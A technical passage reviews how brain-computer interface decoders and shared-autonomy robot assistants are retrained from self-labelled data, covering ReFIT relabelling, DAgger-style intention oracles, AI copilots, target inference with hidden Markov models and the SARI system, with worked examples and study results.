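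Both finger studies compared the decoder retrained on relabelled data with the original, not with one retrained on the unaltered path. This is a minor gap, because retraining a plain linear decoder on that path gives back the original, and a network trained to match its own output has almost nothing to correct. A more serious problem is that Willsey and colleagues set the retrained network's speed scaling to 0.75 of the original's on two of the days, so some of the gain may have come from slower, steadier fingers.

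Small differences in the labelling rule may not matter much. Willsey and colleagues used an alternative rule for their two-finger Kalman filter, which divides the total speed between the fingers according to how far each has to go. Earlier tests had found no statistically significant difference between this rule and the simple reversal.

### Replacing the rotation with an oracle

Rotation works for a cursor because "towards the target" is a direction on a screen. An arm can put the hand in the same place with many combinations of joint angles, so no single rotation of the joint velocities points at a cup. Merel and colleagues therefore generalize the label to the output of an intention oracle, which is any procedure that takes the device's current state and the goal and returns the movement that a person pursuing the goal would want next. ReFIT's velocity rotation is one such oracle. For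 an arm, Merel and colleagues use an optimal control solver, software that searches for the movement that best meets a stated objective.

With an oracle available, decoder training becomes a form of imitation learning in which the decoder copies the oracle without being told the goal. The procedure follows DAgger and runs like this:

1. Start with a rough decoder and an empty dataset.
2. Choose a goal at random and show it to the person.
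3. At each moment, record the neural activity n and the state of the device, and compute the oracle's movement o.
4. Move the device by a blend of oracle and decoder, a = β o + (1 − β) v, where v is the decoded velocity.
5. When the reach ends, add all the recorded moments to the dataset with o as the label, refit the decoder, lower β and go back to step 2.

The executed action a is never used as a label and only determines which states the device visits. Later reaches therefore supply examples from the states the current decoder leads to, each with a label that does not depend on the decoder's output. The decoder can't act as the oracle because it never sees the goal and has to infer the direction from neural activity.

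Merel and colleagues compare three ways of refitting the decoder in step 5. The first, online gradient descent, takes a small corrective step after each reach. The second takes a weighted average of the old decoder and one fitted only to the latest data, D_new = (1 − λ) D_old + λ D_latest, where λ is between 0 and 1. The third, follow-the-leader, refits on all the data collected so far.

They judge these rules by regret, the extra error made along the way compared with having used the best fixed decoder from the start:

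Regret(K) = Σ_k [L_k(D_k) − L_k(D*)]

Here K is the number of reaches, D_k is the decoder in use during reach k, and L_k(D) is the squared difference between decoder D's output and the oracle's labels, summed over that reach. D* is the single decoder that would have done best overall. The main result, adapted from the theory of DAgger, bounds the expected total error by the sum of the best obtainable decoder's error, an allowance for the assisted reaches, and the regret of the refitting rule.

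For a linear decoder with squared error, the regret of follow-the-leader after K reaches grows no faster than log K. The general bound for online gradient descent is of order √K, and the bound for the moving average is of order K. Ignoring constants, the bound on extra error per reach falls from 0.23 after 10 reaches to 0.007 after 1,000 under follow-the-leader, and from 0.32 to 0.03 under gradient descent. Under the moving average it does not fall. These bounds assume that the relation between intention and neural activity stays fixed. When the neural signals drift or the person's attention wanders, the moving average may be useful because it gradually forgets old data.

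In simulated cursor control, follow-the-leader and gradient descent stopped improving after fewer than 10 reaches, and the moving average did worst. A more ambitious test used a physics model of a macaque's arm with 26 joint angles. On each reach, the arm had to approach a randomly placed wand and touch it with thumb and middle finger, while the solver recomputed the best change in all 26 angles at every step. Follow-the-leader again did well. A decoder trained on 2 reaches often moved a shoulder joint the wrong way, while one trained on 30 followed the oracle closely. Decoding improved quickly for the shoulder, which most reaches depend on, and slowly for the small finger joints.

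A regret bound limits a decoder's error against the oracle's labels, but those labels may differ from what the person wanted. If the oracle is wrong, a decoder with very low regret reproduces its mistakes. The simulations leave this problem out because Merel and colleagues generated the artificial neural activity from the oracle's own movements, so the simulated person's intentions always matched the labels. The arm result shows that the method can learn to control 26 joints at once when the labels are right.

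### Lowering the computer's share in steps

Brain-interface researchers call the blend in step 4 assisted control. They use it because a new decoder is nearly useless, and a person who cannot move the cursor at all gets frustrated and produces little usable data. In *Decoding arm speed during reaching*, calibration with a monkey took six blocks of movements. The computer drove the cursor alone in the first block (β = 1), and the researchers lowered its share by 0.2 after each block, until the monkey had full control in the sixth. The computer's command sped up at the start of each movement and slowed near the target, as a natural reach does.

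Lowering the system's share of control in steps also reduces reliance on the assumption that the person behaves the same with and without help. Someone watching a cursor move by itself may produce different neural activity from someone steering it. With less help, the later data come from conditions close to those in which the person will use the decoder.

However, the researchers refitted the decoder to the blended velocity, not to the computer's command alone. The effect is easy to calculate for a plain linear decoder refitted on one block at a time:

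D_new = β D_auto + (1 − β) D_old

Here D_auto is the decoder that would result from fitting the computer's commands alone. This is the moving-average rule with λ equal to β. The computer's commands, which point at the target, contribute four fifths of the new decoder after the block with β = 0.8 but only one fifth after the block with β = 0.2, and the rest comes from the old decoder. In the last block, β = 0, so the labels are the decoder's own output and refitting on that block alone would change nothing. The labels therefore became less informative as the monkey's behaviour became more representative. Storing the oracle's movement as the label at every value of β, as Merel and colleagues propose, avoids this trade-off. The monkey study compared types of decoder, not labelling schemes, so it does not show how much the choice of labels matters in practice.

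How much people change between conditions depends on the conditions compared. According to *Decoding arm speed during reaching*, most neurons change the direction they respond to most strongly when a monkey switches from moving its arm to controlling a cursor. *Robust Brain-Machine Interface Design Using Optimal Feedback Control Modeling* cites such differences as the reason for refitting decoders while the subject is controlling the cursor. Subjects seem to change less once they are using a decoder modelled on natural control of the arm. Kao and colleagues report no substantial change in these users' neural activity, and no improvement over days of the kind that learning would bring.

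A user who does adapt is harder to model, because the person and the decoder are then adjusting to each other. Merel, Pianto and colleagues (2015) treat this as a joint optimisation in *Encoder-Decoder Optimization for Brain-Computer Interfaces*. Under their assumptions, mutual adaptation cannot outperform an ideal fixed decoder whose user has learned to use it as well as possible. That favours choosing a good decoder and keeping it fixed, at least while the neural signals are stable.

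### Learning while a copilot helps to steer

In assisted calibration the help is eventually withdrawn, but a system built at the University of California, Los Angeles keeps providing it. *Non-invasive brain-machine interface control with artificial intelligence copilots* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2024) describes the system, which reads brain signals from electrodes on the scalp and uses a program called a copilot to help finish each movement. These signals are much noisier than those from implanted electrodes. Three healthy people and one man with paralysed legs took part. The man steered a cursor by attempting to move his left leg, his right leg or both, or by keeping still, and the decoder turned his brain signals into cursor velocities.

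Scalp electrodes also pick up eye movements, and people look where they want the cursor to go, so a decoder trained in the ordinary way might learn to follow the eyes. The researchers therefore designed a training task in which the prompt "left leg" could appear at any of eight positions around the screen. The cursor moved towards the prompt when the decoder read the prompted action, and away from it when the decoder read the opposite one. The label was the prompted action, which was unrelated to where the person was looking or which way the cursor moved. When the researchers tried to recover the prompt's position from the decoder's internal features, they were right 8 per cent of the time, no better than the 12.5 per cent expected from guessing.

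After this training they froze the neural network that reads the scalp signals. A Kalman filter after the network kept adapting, with corrections similar to ReFIT's, and this removed biases that built up as the signals drifted. They trained the copilot separately, by reinforcement learning on simulated filter output, to drive the cursor towards one of the possible targets. Sangjoon Lee, one of the researchers, says in the University of Illinois' *AI-Powered Co-pilot Offers New Autonomy for People with Paralysis* that the copilot infers intent from the surroundings, the history of control and the decoder's current output.

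The supplement to the journal version, *Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots* (2025), describes continuous adaptation during the training task, where no copilot was steering. It does not specify which velocity the filter learned from while the copilot was also moving the cursor. The choice would matter because the decoded velocity can differ from the executed one. For example, if the decoder reads (3, 4), the copilot outputs (10, 0) and β is 0.5, the cursor moves at (6.5, 2).

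| Signal used as the label | Label | What the filter would learn |
|---|---|---|
| The cursor's velocity as it was | (6.5, 2) | The copilot's steering as if it were the person's |
| The cursor's velocity, rotated to the target | (6.8, 0) | The right direction, with the copilot's speed mixed in |
| The decoder's own velocity, rotated to the target | (5, 0) | The right direction, at the decoder's own speed |

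Using the cursor's unaltered velocity as the label would be the worst choice. The copilot steers partly by the decoder's output, so the decoder would be trained on its own guess, strengthened by the copilot. If the experimenters know the target, rotation corrects the direction regardless of who moved the cursor. The speed in the middle row is still about a third too high, so the cursor would tend to overshoot once the copilot was off.

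*Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces*, a review, reports that with the copilot, healthy participants hit targets 2.1 times as fast and the paralysed man 3.9 times as fast. The preprint had given a figure of up to 4.3. In a second task, participants used a robotic arm to move four blocks to set places. According to *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025), an announcement from UCLA's Samueli engineering school, the man finished in about six and a half minutes with the copilot and could not finish without it. These figures measure the combined performance of the person and the copilot, so they cannot show whether the decoder got better at reading his signals.

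The arm trials also included an action that nobody intended. In some early trials, the software chose which nearby block the arm would pick up based on the block's distance and the direction of the decoded velocity, and once it chose the wrong one. The arm carried out the software's prediction exactly, and the researchers could recognize the error only because they had prescribed the order of the blocks. In a kitchen, where no order is prescribed, the log would record the wrong object as the person's choice.

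### When people do not aim straight at the target

One objection to relabelling is that it swaps one assumption about the person's unobservable intention for another. Retraining on the cursor's path assumes that the decoder was right, while ReFIT assumes that the person was aiming straight at the target at every moment.

The new assumption does have better support, because the person has agreed to reach a visible target whose position the system also has, and anyone who gets there efficiently cannot have been aiming far from it for long. The assumption also only needs to hold during calibration. The finished decoder turns neural activity into velocity without using target positions, so a person who aimed straight at targets during calibration can later draw a curve with it.

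Merel and colleagues tested how much harm a wrong oracle does by giving their simulated users intentions that differed from the labels. The decoder got gradually worse as random variation around the straight line increased. A constant error did not hurt performance. If a user always aims 30 degrees to the left of the target, the decoder learns to turn everything 30 degrees to the right, so the cursor goes to the target even though the decoder's output always differs from the direction the user intended.

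Curved reaches are harder to deal with. In this test, the simulated user aimed to one side of the target when far away and turned toward it on approach. The decoder has no information about the target's distance, so it applies the same correction at every distance. If the user's aim is off by 40 degrees at the start and accurate at the end, a 20-degree correction is too small at first and too large later. Performance fell gradually as the initial angle increased and was noticeably worse at 45 degrees, although the simulated user could still do the task.

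Obstacles can make relabelling worse than leaving the data alone. Suppose something blocks the direct path to a target on the right, and the person steers up and around it. The decoder correctly decodes the signal as (3, 4). ReFIT would change this to (5, 0), which points straight into the obstacle, and so teach the decoder to misread the person's signal. An optimal control oracle can produce the detour if the designer includes the obstacle in the objective. But people also avoid things that no designer has listed, such as a cup they don't want to pass close to, so the oracle's labels are reliable only if the objective captures what the person cares about.

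People also steer to counter the decoder's own faults. In *Decoding arm speed during reaching*, the cursor tended to drift with one of the decoders, and the monkey seemed to need extra effort to hold it in the target, perhaps by aiming against the drift. Suppose a decoder adds a constant rightward drift of 1, and the person has learned to cancel it. To hold still they push left at 1, to move right at 5 they push right at 4, and to move left at 5 they push left at 6. Labels taken from the cursor's path are 0, 5 to the right and 5 to the left, and ReFIT gives the same labels because every movement already points at the target. The refitted decoder therefore keeps the drift, and the person must keep compensating for it. The remedy is to collect some data before the person has learned to compensate, or to compare their neural activity with activity from an earlier period without drift.

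Timing causes a smaller error of the same type. People see the cursor with a delay, so their aim at any moment fits the cursor's position a fraction of a second earlier. Merel and colleagues suggest oracles that allow for the delay. Where the oracle is still imperfect, they suggest combining its labels with a reward for reaching the target, which requires no assumption about how the person got there.

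All these repairs need a known target. *Guiding functional reorganization of motor redundancy using a body-machine interface* notes that this kind of decoder adaptation may not be feasible when the user's goal is less clear and cannot be reasonably estimated. This is normally the case for someone using a cursor at home, who chooses their own buttons and never announces which one. The target then has to be inferred, usually from where the cursor ended up, so the label again depends partly on the decoder's own output.

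## Inferring the target from the system's own output

When someone types at home with a brain-controlled cursor, it is fairly safe to assume they wanted the key they clicked. Jarosiewicz, Sarma and colleagues (2015), in *Virtual typing by people with tetraplegia using a self-calibrating intracortical brain-computer interface*, used this assumption to retrain the decoder. Their method, retrospective target inference, treats the clicked position as the target of the movement that led to it. Each moment of that movement gets a label pointing from the cursor to the clicked key, as if an experimenter had prescribed the key. These are pseudo-labels, because the system's own decoders produced the path and usually the click.

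People pause while typing, so the method has to leave out the time when they were not trying to move. It uses only the moments in the five seconds before each click when the cursor was getting closer to the clicked key. It also leaves out the moments just before the click and those when the cursor was almost on the key.

Four people paralysed by stroke or motor neurone disease typed on an on-screen keyboard, first with a decoder calibrated on prompted targets and then with one retrained on their own typing. Over 19 sessions they averaged 11.4 correct characters a minute with the first decoder and 12.0 with the second, a difference within the margin of error. One woman then typed in six sessions over 42 days with no prompted calibration after the first day, and she maintained her speed. The series ended when the click decoder, a separate program that the method did not retrain, became unreliable.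 *Retrospectively supervised click decoder calibration for self-calibrating point-and-click brain-computer interfaces* (Jarosiewicz, Sarma and colleagues, 2017) later extended retrospective labelling to clicks.

The inferred targets were not solely responsible for this stability. Neural signals drift in two ways. A neuron's average activity can rise or fall, which adds a constant push to the cursor, and software can estimate and subtract that push without knowing any target. A neuron can also start responding to a different direction of movement, and then the decoder has to change. In one session, the researchers switched off all automatic correction and a man's typing rate collapsed. Restoring only the subtraction brought it back to 11.6 correct selections a minute. Retraining on inferred targets gave 11.1, and returning to the decoder from the start of the session, with the subtraction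 still on, gave 13.5. So over an hour or two, the constant push caused most of the decline.

Changes in direction matter more over days. Wilson and colleagues measured the angle between decoders fitted to the same person at different times, where 0 degrees means identical weights and 90 degrees means nothing in common. The angle was typically 41 degrees between two decoders fitted within one session and 71 degrees between decoders fitted one to two weeks apart.

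### A target for every moment

Retrospective target inference needs a click, so it learns nothing while the person hovers over a menu or reads a page. Wilson and colleagues instead used a hidden Markov model, which describes an unobserved sequence through an observed one. The hidden sequence is the person's target over time, and the observed sequence is the cursor's position and decoded velocity every 20 milliseconds. The model divides the screen into a 20-by-20 grid, so there are 400 possible targets at any moment.

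It makes two assumptions. One is that people mostly keep the same target from one moment to the next. If H_t is the target at step t, then

P(H_t = i | H_t−1 = j) = 0.999 if i = j, and 0.001/399 otherwise.

A switch to any particular square is so improbable that it takes a run of readings in favour of that square to outweigh it. The other assumption is that the cursor tends to move towards the target. Let θ be the angle between the cursor's direction and the direction to square h, and d the distance to h. The probability of the observed direction, if h is the target, is

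exp(κ(d) cos θ) / (2π I₀(κ(d))), with κ(d) = κ₀ / (1 + exp(−s(d − d₀)))

I₀ is a standard function that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The formula is the same as for the noisily rational chooser, with cos θ as the reward, except that κ now reflects the decoder's errors as well as the person's. Far from the target, κ(d) is close to its maximum κ₀. Near the target, a tiny change in position can change the angle greatly, so κ(d) falls towards zero and the direction has little effect on the inferred target. The constant s sets how sharply κ(d) falls, and d₀ sets the distance at which it does.

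Neither assumption mentions keys or clicks, so the same model works in a web browser. A standard search then finds the most likely sequence of targets, Ĥ. A second calculation gives the probability of every square at every moment, using what happened afterwards as well as before. The new decoder D minimises

Σ_t w_t |D n_t − (Ĥ_t − c_t)|², with w_t = max_h P(H_t = h | all observations)²

where n_t is the neural activity and c_t the cursor's position. The weight w_t measures confidence. If the likeliest square has a probability of 0.9, the moment gets a weight of 0.81; if it has a probability of 0.3, the weight is 0.09.

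### One large step or many small ones

The researchers first tried the method on data from 73 sessions, recorded between 2016 and 2021, in which a man paralysed by a spinal cord injury steered a cursor to targets. They paired the sessions, fitted a decoder to the earlier session in each pair, used each method to update the decoder on half of the later session, and scored the result on the other half.

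Two of the rival methods align signal distributions instead of guessing at targets. They look for a transformation that makes today's neural activity resemble the activity on a reference day, and the old decoder then reads the transformed signals. According to a review by Dong, Wang and colleagues (2023), *Neural Decoding for Intracortical Brain–Computer Interfaces*, one alignment method kept monkeys' cursors working through five-day experiments.

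In the 239 pairs where the old decoder still worked reasonably well after the constant push was removed, this correction alone gave 78 per cent of the score of a decoder retrained on known targets. The hidden Markov model and both alignment methods reached about 90 per cent, and averaging the outputs of the model and one alignment method reached 96 per cent. But every method did badly when the sessions were far apart, and failed completely when the two days' decoders differed by more than about 90 degrees.

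The participant's neural patterns drifted too much for a single update to correct the decoder after a long gap. The cosine of the angle between the patterns on two days shrank by about 9 per cent for each day between them. At this rate, the patterns are 24 degrees apart after one day, 67 after ten, and almost 90 after sixty. Wilson and colleagues therefore simulated a user whose signals drifted at this rate for 60 days, and compared updating the first day's decoder in one step with updating the previous day's decoder every day. The simulated user saw the cursor with a delay of a fifth of a second, steered it to a target and held it there for half a second. Each trial lasted at most 10 seconds. Each method had 400 seconds of use to learn from, and the researchers ran it 200 times.

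| Seconds per trial on day 60 | Updated in one step from day 0 | Updated every day |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed decoder, with only its speed retuned | 9.6 | |
| Retraining on known targets | | 1.5 |
| Hidden Markov model | 7.9 | 1.5 |
| Retrospective target inference | 8.4 | 1.8 |
| Alignment | 8.6 | About 3, with some sessions uncontrollable |

With daily updates, neither way of inferring targets did significantly worse than using the true targets. Wilson and colleagues simulated steady drift, with little variation from day to day, which favors daily updating. They argue that drift will also be steady in future implants with more electrodes, because irregular changes in single channels average out. A sudden jump on one day would be a harder test for daily updating.

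### How an inferred target removes an old error

Daily alignment and daily target inference both start from yesterday's decoder, so both could inherit its mistakes. Wilson and colleagues tested this in simulation. They ran chained alignment until the decoder was at least 70 degrees out, then continued for five more days with either alignment or one of two methods that infer targets. With plenty of data, alignment avoided adding new errors but never removed the old ones. Both target-inference methods brought the error far below where it had started.

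Chained alignment reaches the reference day by combining all the daily transformations, so an error in any of them stays in the total. In outline, if e_k is the error on day k and η_k is the mistake made in that day's estimate, alignment gives

e_k = e_k−1 + η_k

while inferring targets gives e_k = η_k, provided yesterday's decoder still lets the person reach some targets. Suppose the daily mistakes are independent and typically 5 degrees. After 60 days the error under alignment is typically 5 × √60, or about 39 degrees, and under inferred targets it is still about 5.

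Wilson and colleagues think the decoder's output contains information about the true target because the user sees the cursor going wrong and steers against the error.

For example, the misreading decoder from the previous section turns an attempt to move right, (5, 0), into (3, 4), a rotation of about 53 degrees. The person wants key A, 10 centimetres to the right. Another key, B, is 10 centimetres straight up. The cursor sets off up and to the right. The person sees this and aims at A from the new position, and the decoder rotates that attempt by 53 degrees too. As long as the person keeps re-aiming, the cursor curves towards A, getting closer at 5 × cos 53°, or 3 centimetres a second. Halfway there, it is at about (7, 4) and moving horizontally. It comes within a centimetre of A after 3 seconds, compared with 1.8 seconds for a good decoder.

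With κ = 1, each reading at the start multiplies the odds of B, the wrong key, over A by 1.2. Halfway along, the cursor's direction is 53 degrees off A but 139 degrees off B, and each reading multiplies the odds of A over B by 3.9. The model infers the target from the whole path, so it chooses A and gives even the opening moments a label pointing at A. These labels are correct because the person was aiming at A throughout, even though the decoder's output was always wrong, and retraining on them removes the rotation.

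None of this can happen with a recording. When the participant made the recordings, that day's decoder controlled the cursor he was watching. An old decoder run on the same neural activity repeatedly outputs (3, 4), but he never saw that output, so his brain never responded to it. An hour of such data points up and to the right as consistently as a minute does. This is why the hidden Markov model failed on distant pairs of recorded sessions but recovered from large errors in a simulation with a user who could react. It also means that tests on recordings can make this kind of method look worse than it would be in use.

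Gürel and Mehring (2012), in *Unsupervised adaptation of brain machine interface decoders*, earlier used people's corrections without inferring a target. Their simulated user sends larger and more variable signals when the decoder misreads them, because it has more errors to correct. The algorithm adds up the squared signals over a recent period, tries random changes to the decoder, and learns which settings go with a smaller total. In simulation, this kept control precise while the signals drifted. But the total indicates only that something is wrong, whereas an inferred target shows which way the cursor should have moved. A real person who gave up would also send small signals, and the algorithm would treat that as success.

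### Tests with two participants

The man whose recordings Wilson and colleagues had used then tried the method live, in five sessions over 28 days. Targets appeared at random positions, and he selected each one by holding the cursor on it for half a second. Each session alternated among three decoders: a fixed one with the constant push subtracted, one with alignment, and one retrained after every block by the hidden Markov model, which never received the target positions. After the first day, the only prompted calibration was 30 seconds of rest at the start of each session, which the software used to set the cursor's resting speed to zero.

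The retrained decoder was consistently the fastest, and its lead was largest on the days when the man's neural activity differed most from day 0. In the second week, when he only imagined following a cursor that moved by itself, the retrained decoder's output correlated better with the target direction than alignment's did, by 0.14, or 81 per cent. The fixed decoder needed 6.8 seconds per target on day 14 but only 3.6 on day 28, presumably because his neural activity had returned to roughly its original pattern.

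Because of that return, the longest gap without retraining, from day 14 to day 28, ended when the signals were unusually easy to decode. The test therefore does not show that the method can work across two weeks of steady drift. In this test, the alignment method always mapped directly back to day 0, never through a chain of days, so the finding that chained alignment accumulates errors comes from simulation alone. The test involved one man doing a cued task, so he always had a target and was always trying to reach it.

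A second participant, a 37-year-old man with a spinal cord injury, used his cursor for more everyday activities, writing emails, browsing the web and reading e-books over three sessions. Wilson and colleagues trained decoders on targets inferred from this activity and tested them on separate tasks from the same days, in which the targets were known. With less than about 20 minutes of data, the hidden Markov model generally beat retrospective target inference, though on one day the older method was slightly better at 20 to 40 minutes. Adding clicks to the model made almost no difference. With more data, performance came closer to that of a decoder trained on known targets but did not match it.

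Confidence weighting, which had helped with the first man's recordings, made things worse here, possibly because the model has no state for "not trying to go anywhere". If the cursor drifts steadily towards a corner while someone reads, the model will assign a high probability to that corner being the target. A cruder method, scaling each label to the speed the decoder had produced at that moment, helped a great deal. Periods when the cursor barely moved then counted for little. This scaling brings the old decoder's speed back into the labels, as ReFIT does.

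The researchers also chose favourable sessions, from days when the man's control was reasonable throughout, and he never steered with the retrained decoders.

### When the corrections stop

Inferring the target this way works only if the person can bring the cursor at least roughly to where they want it. In the example above, a rotation of 90 degrees would make the cursor circle A, and a larger one would drive it away. A person can learn to compensate by aiming to one side, but until they do, their corrections won't bring the cursor closer to A.

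Jarosiewicz and colleagues tested how much neural change retrospective target inference could correct by randomly changing the preferred directions of some or all of 80 simulated neurons. With a quarter or half of the neurons changed, the method restored control in all 20 runs, within one or two three-minute blocks. With three quarters changed it succeeded in 17 of 20 runs, and with all of them changed, in 2 of 20. In those two runs, the random changes canceled out enough for the cursor to reach four targets. The labels from those targets improved the decoder slightly, which let the cursor reach more targets in the next block, and control was perfect after four blocks. The simulated user always aimed straight at the target, so a real person who compensates for errors might do better.

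Users make fewer selections when the signal is weak. When Wilson and colleagues reduced their simulated signal to about 40 per cent of the participant's typical strength, retrospective target inference performed worse than even alignment, because users seldom held the cursor on a target long enough to select it. The hidden Markov model, which does not need selections, kept its lead until the weakest setting, about a fifth of his typical strength, where it was no longer significantly better.

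All these methods also need a decoder that already works. In *Self-Calibrating BCIs*, Grizou, De la Torre-Ortiz and Ruotsalo (2025) do without one in a different task. They recover a face that someone has in mind from scalp recordings made while the person looks at other faces.

The system should label its own output only where the person could see it and had time to correct it. It should give uncertain labels less weight, but only after a check on some known targets shows that the weighting helps. The constant push should be removed first, since that needs no labels. Removing it made retraining on inferred targets possible again in the session where typing collapsed. Updates should be frequent enough that each corrects only a little drift. If selections become rare, a few minutes of prompted targets are safer than another round of inferred ones.

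Current home systems use inferred labels selectively. The review *Implanted cortical neuroprosthetics for speech and movement restoration* (Muirhead, Layard Horsfall and colleagues, 2024) reports that continuous recalibration kept a handwriting decoder above 90 per cent accuracy for more than a year without separate retraining. The home system of Card and colleagues trains its speech decoder on about two thirds of the new sentences that the user confirms, and keeps an update only if it does better on the remaining third. The system updates its cursor decoder only during a task with known targets.

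Inferred targets are less reliable when the copilot also steers the cursor. If it guesses the wrong key and drives the cursor there quickly, the path is straight, the person has hardly any time to resist, and the hidden Markov model gives the wrong key a high probability. Giving the model the decoder's velocity instead of the cursor's would help, because a resisting person's signals point away from the wrong key. The copilot would also have to move slowly enough for the resistance to show up in those signals.

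## Retraining between sessions of shared control

When a person controls a robot arm with a joystick, the log records which way they pushed at every moment, even when the arm moved in a different direction. Engineers therefore don't have to infer the intended movement, which is the hardest part of retraining a neural decoder. The software still has to work out which task the person had in mind and learn how to help with it next time. Jonnavittula and colleagues built SARI (Shared Autonomy across Repeated Interaction) to learn both from ordinary use, without being given a list of tasks.

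### How SARI learns a task

SARI has three small neural networks. The encoder takes ξ, the arm's positions and the person's commands so far in a session, and outputs a probability distribution over z, a short list of numbers that represents the task. Sessions with similar commands should get similar values of z.

The policy, π, takes the arm's current position s and the value of z and outputs the robot's action a_R. The software trains the encoder and the policy together. It cuts a past session at some moment k, gives the encoder everything before the cut, and adjusts both networks to minimise

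E_z |a_H,k − π(s_k, z)|²

The training loss is the squared difference between the person's next command and the policy's output, so the robot learns to move the arm the way this person pushes it, including any detour they like to take around a glass.

The discriminator sets the blending weight β. It learns to tell real sessions from distorted copies, which the software makes by bending the recorded paths. In use, it scores how closely the current position and command resemble past sessions. β rises when the resemblance is close and otherwise falls towards 0, leaving the person in control.

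After each session, the software adds the record to its dataset, and from time to time retrains all three networks between sessions. In one experiment, training took less than 10 minutes per model, compared with more than 8 hours for CASA, another method, which learns a separate cost function for each task.

### Keeping the robot's movements out of the evidence

SARI logs the person's commands but not the robot's actions. Jonnavittula and Losey (2021), in *Learning to Share Autonomy Across Repeated Interaction*, chose this for the same reason as Javdani and colleagues, to keep the robot from treating its own actions as evidence for its guess. Omitting the robot's actions applies the do-operator correction described earlier. It also protects retraining, because the policy's training target is the person's command, not the arm's motion.

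The protection is incomplete, because the log still contains the arm's positions, which the robot helped to produce. In past fridge sessions the arm was near the fridge. If the robot has just pulled the arm there by mistake, the positions alone may lead the encoder to output the fridge task, whatever the person does with the joystick. The corrected formula for goal inference uses the position only to judge how likely the command was from that position, but nothing restricts a trained network in this way. The discriminator partly compensates. If the person pushes away from the fridge when the arm is next to it, the behavior looks unlike earlier sessions, so β should drop.

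DeCastro, Silva and colleagues (2024), in *Dreaming to Assist*, made the opposite choice for a simulated racing car that a driver and an assistant steer together. Their assistant infers whether the driver wants to overtake or stay behind from the motion that the two produce together. They argue that this motion mostly reflects the driver, because training penalises the assistant for large interventions and rewards it for acting as an expert with the inferred intention would. That reward doesn't help if the inference is wrong. Unlike an arm in a kitchen, the assistant could also train on correct labels, because every simulated driver had a fixed intention that the researchers knew.

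### What the user studies tested

In the first of three studies of SARI, ten people used a joystick to steer a seven-jointed robot arm. They did two tasks that were new to the robot, reaching a cup and opening a drawer, nine times each, and SARI retrained after every three attempts. At first the robot left the steering to them. After SARI had trained on six attempts, people spent significantly less of the drawer task steering than they did without help. On two goals that the robot already knew, SARI reduced steering about as much as an established method that was given the goals' positions in advance.

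The established method failed on the drawer. Its only possible goals were a notepad and a roll of tape, so it interpreted pushes towards the drawer as pushes towards the notepad beside it. The person kept pushing towards the drawer while the robot pulled towards the notepad, and the arm got stuck.

Ten other people then used a six-jointed arm to drop a lemon in a pan, pour soup and stir, with β capped at 0.6. When the task was new to the robot, CASA's average β stayed close to the cap, as if the task were familiar, and people took longer than they did without help. SARI's β was significantly lower. Nine of the ten preferred SARI to both CASA and unassisted steering. One disabled person who operates robot arms every day then controlled the arm remotely for an hour, using live video and buttons on a web page. In six runs, this person also steered less with SARI than without help.

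Only the first study shows much about self-guided data. To save time, the researchers trained the second study's models on expert demonstrations, and the robot in the third study also started from expert demonstrations. The first study had ten people and two new tasks, with models trained on three or six attempts, and the robot hardly helped in the first three. None of the studies compared SARI with a version retrained on the arm's executed motion, so they don't measure how much the command-only rule contributes.

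In simulations of longer use, SARI's error stayed about the same as the number of goals grew to 20. But its assistance got worse as the number of kitchen skills, such as stabbing fruit and pushing a bowl, grew to eight, partly because different skills pass through the same positions.

### How far from the goal the arm can settle

Take an arm that moves along a line, with the robot steering for an old goal g and the person for a new one, g*, each with a strength proportional to the distance left. As in the kitchen example, the arm stops where the two inputs cancel:

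s = βg + (1 − β)g*

Jonnavittula and colleagues prove that the arm settles at most β|g* − g| from the person's goal, where |g* − g| is the distance between the new goal and the old one. If the goals are 20 centimetres apart, the arm can settle up to 10 centimetres away with β capped at 0.5, or up to 12 centimetres away with the second study's cap of 0.6.

This is the limit for a robot that is as confident as the cap allows. If the discriminator notices that something is new, the limit becomes

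E[β] × σ_D² / (σ_D² + σ_H²) × |g* − g|

where σ_D is the spread of the person's past commands and σ_H the spread of today's. The expected weight E[β] falls quickly as the new goal gets further from the old one:

E[β] = exp(−(g* − g)² / (2(σ_D² + σ_H²))) / √(2π(σ_D² + σ_H²))

If both spreads are 10 centimetres and the cap is 0.5, the formulas give these limits:

| Distance between old and new goal | Furthest the arm can settle from the new goal |
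|---|---|
| 10 cm | 5 cm |
| 20 cm | 10 cm |
| 30 cm | 4.5 cm |
| 40 cm | 1 cm |

The worst case is a new goal fairly close to the old one, because the person's pushes then resemble those for the familiar task. A cup on the counter beside the fridge would be harder for the system than a cup across the room. The exact figures deserve little weight, because the formula sets β equal to a probability density, which depends on the unit of length (metres here).

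In tests with simulated users, the measured error was close to the formula's value when the discriminator was unsure and below the limit when the discriminator was confident. A lower cap reduces the possible error but makes the person steer more on every familiar task. The proof covers a single session with a person who pushes more gently as they approach their goal. It does not cover what the robot later learns from that session.

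### An illustration: retraining on executed motion

A small model shows what the command-only rule prevents. This is an illustration, not an experiment. Keep the arm on its line, with the robot's old goal at 0 and the person's true goal at 20 centimetres. Suppose β stays fixed, the software takes the place where the arm settled as the new goal, and it uses only the latest session. The learned goal after each session is

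g′ = βg + (1 − β)g*

Each session multiplies the remaining error by β. Training on commands can instead recover the true goal. When the arm settles at 10 centimetres, the person is still pushing towards 20 with a strength of 10, and adding the push to the position gives 20.

| Learned goal after session | Executed motion, β = 0.5 | Executed motion, β = 0.9 | Commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 cm | 2 cm | 20 cm |
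| 2 | 15 cm | 3.8 cm | 20 cm |
| 3 | 17.5 cm | 5.4 cm | 20 cm |
| 5 | 19.4 cm | 8.2 cm | 20 cm |

At β = 0.9, the error after five sessions is still about 11.8 centimetres, and getting within 1 centimetre takes 29 sessions. At β = 1 the robot never learns the new goal, because the arm always ends at the old one. So executed motion contains information about the person's goal as long as they have some control, but the robot learns more slowly when it helps more.

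Data from an old goal slow learning further. Suppose the log holds ten sessions from the old goal, and the software averages over everything. After five new sessions at β = 0.5, training on executed motion gives an estimate of 3.6 centimetres for the goal. Training on commands gives 6.7, which is better but still low because it averages ten sessions at 0 with five at 20. SARI's encoder is meant to avoid this by treating the two goals as different tasks.

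People also stop correcting the robot once the result is good enough. If this person accepts anything within 3 centimetres, at β = 0.5 they stop pushing after the third session, when the robot heads for 17.5. Every later session ends at 17.5, so the error of 2.5 centimetres is permanent. With other values of β or other starting points, the permanent error could be anything up to 3 centimetres. Switching to command-only training at that point wouldn't help, because the person no longer sends any commands.

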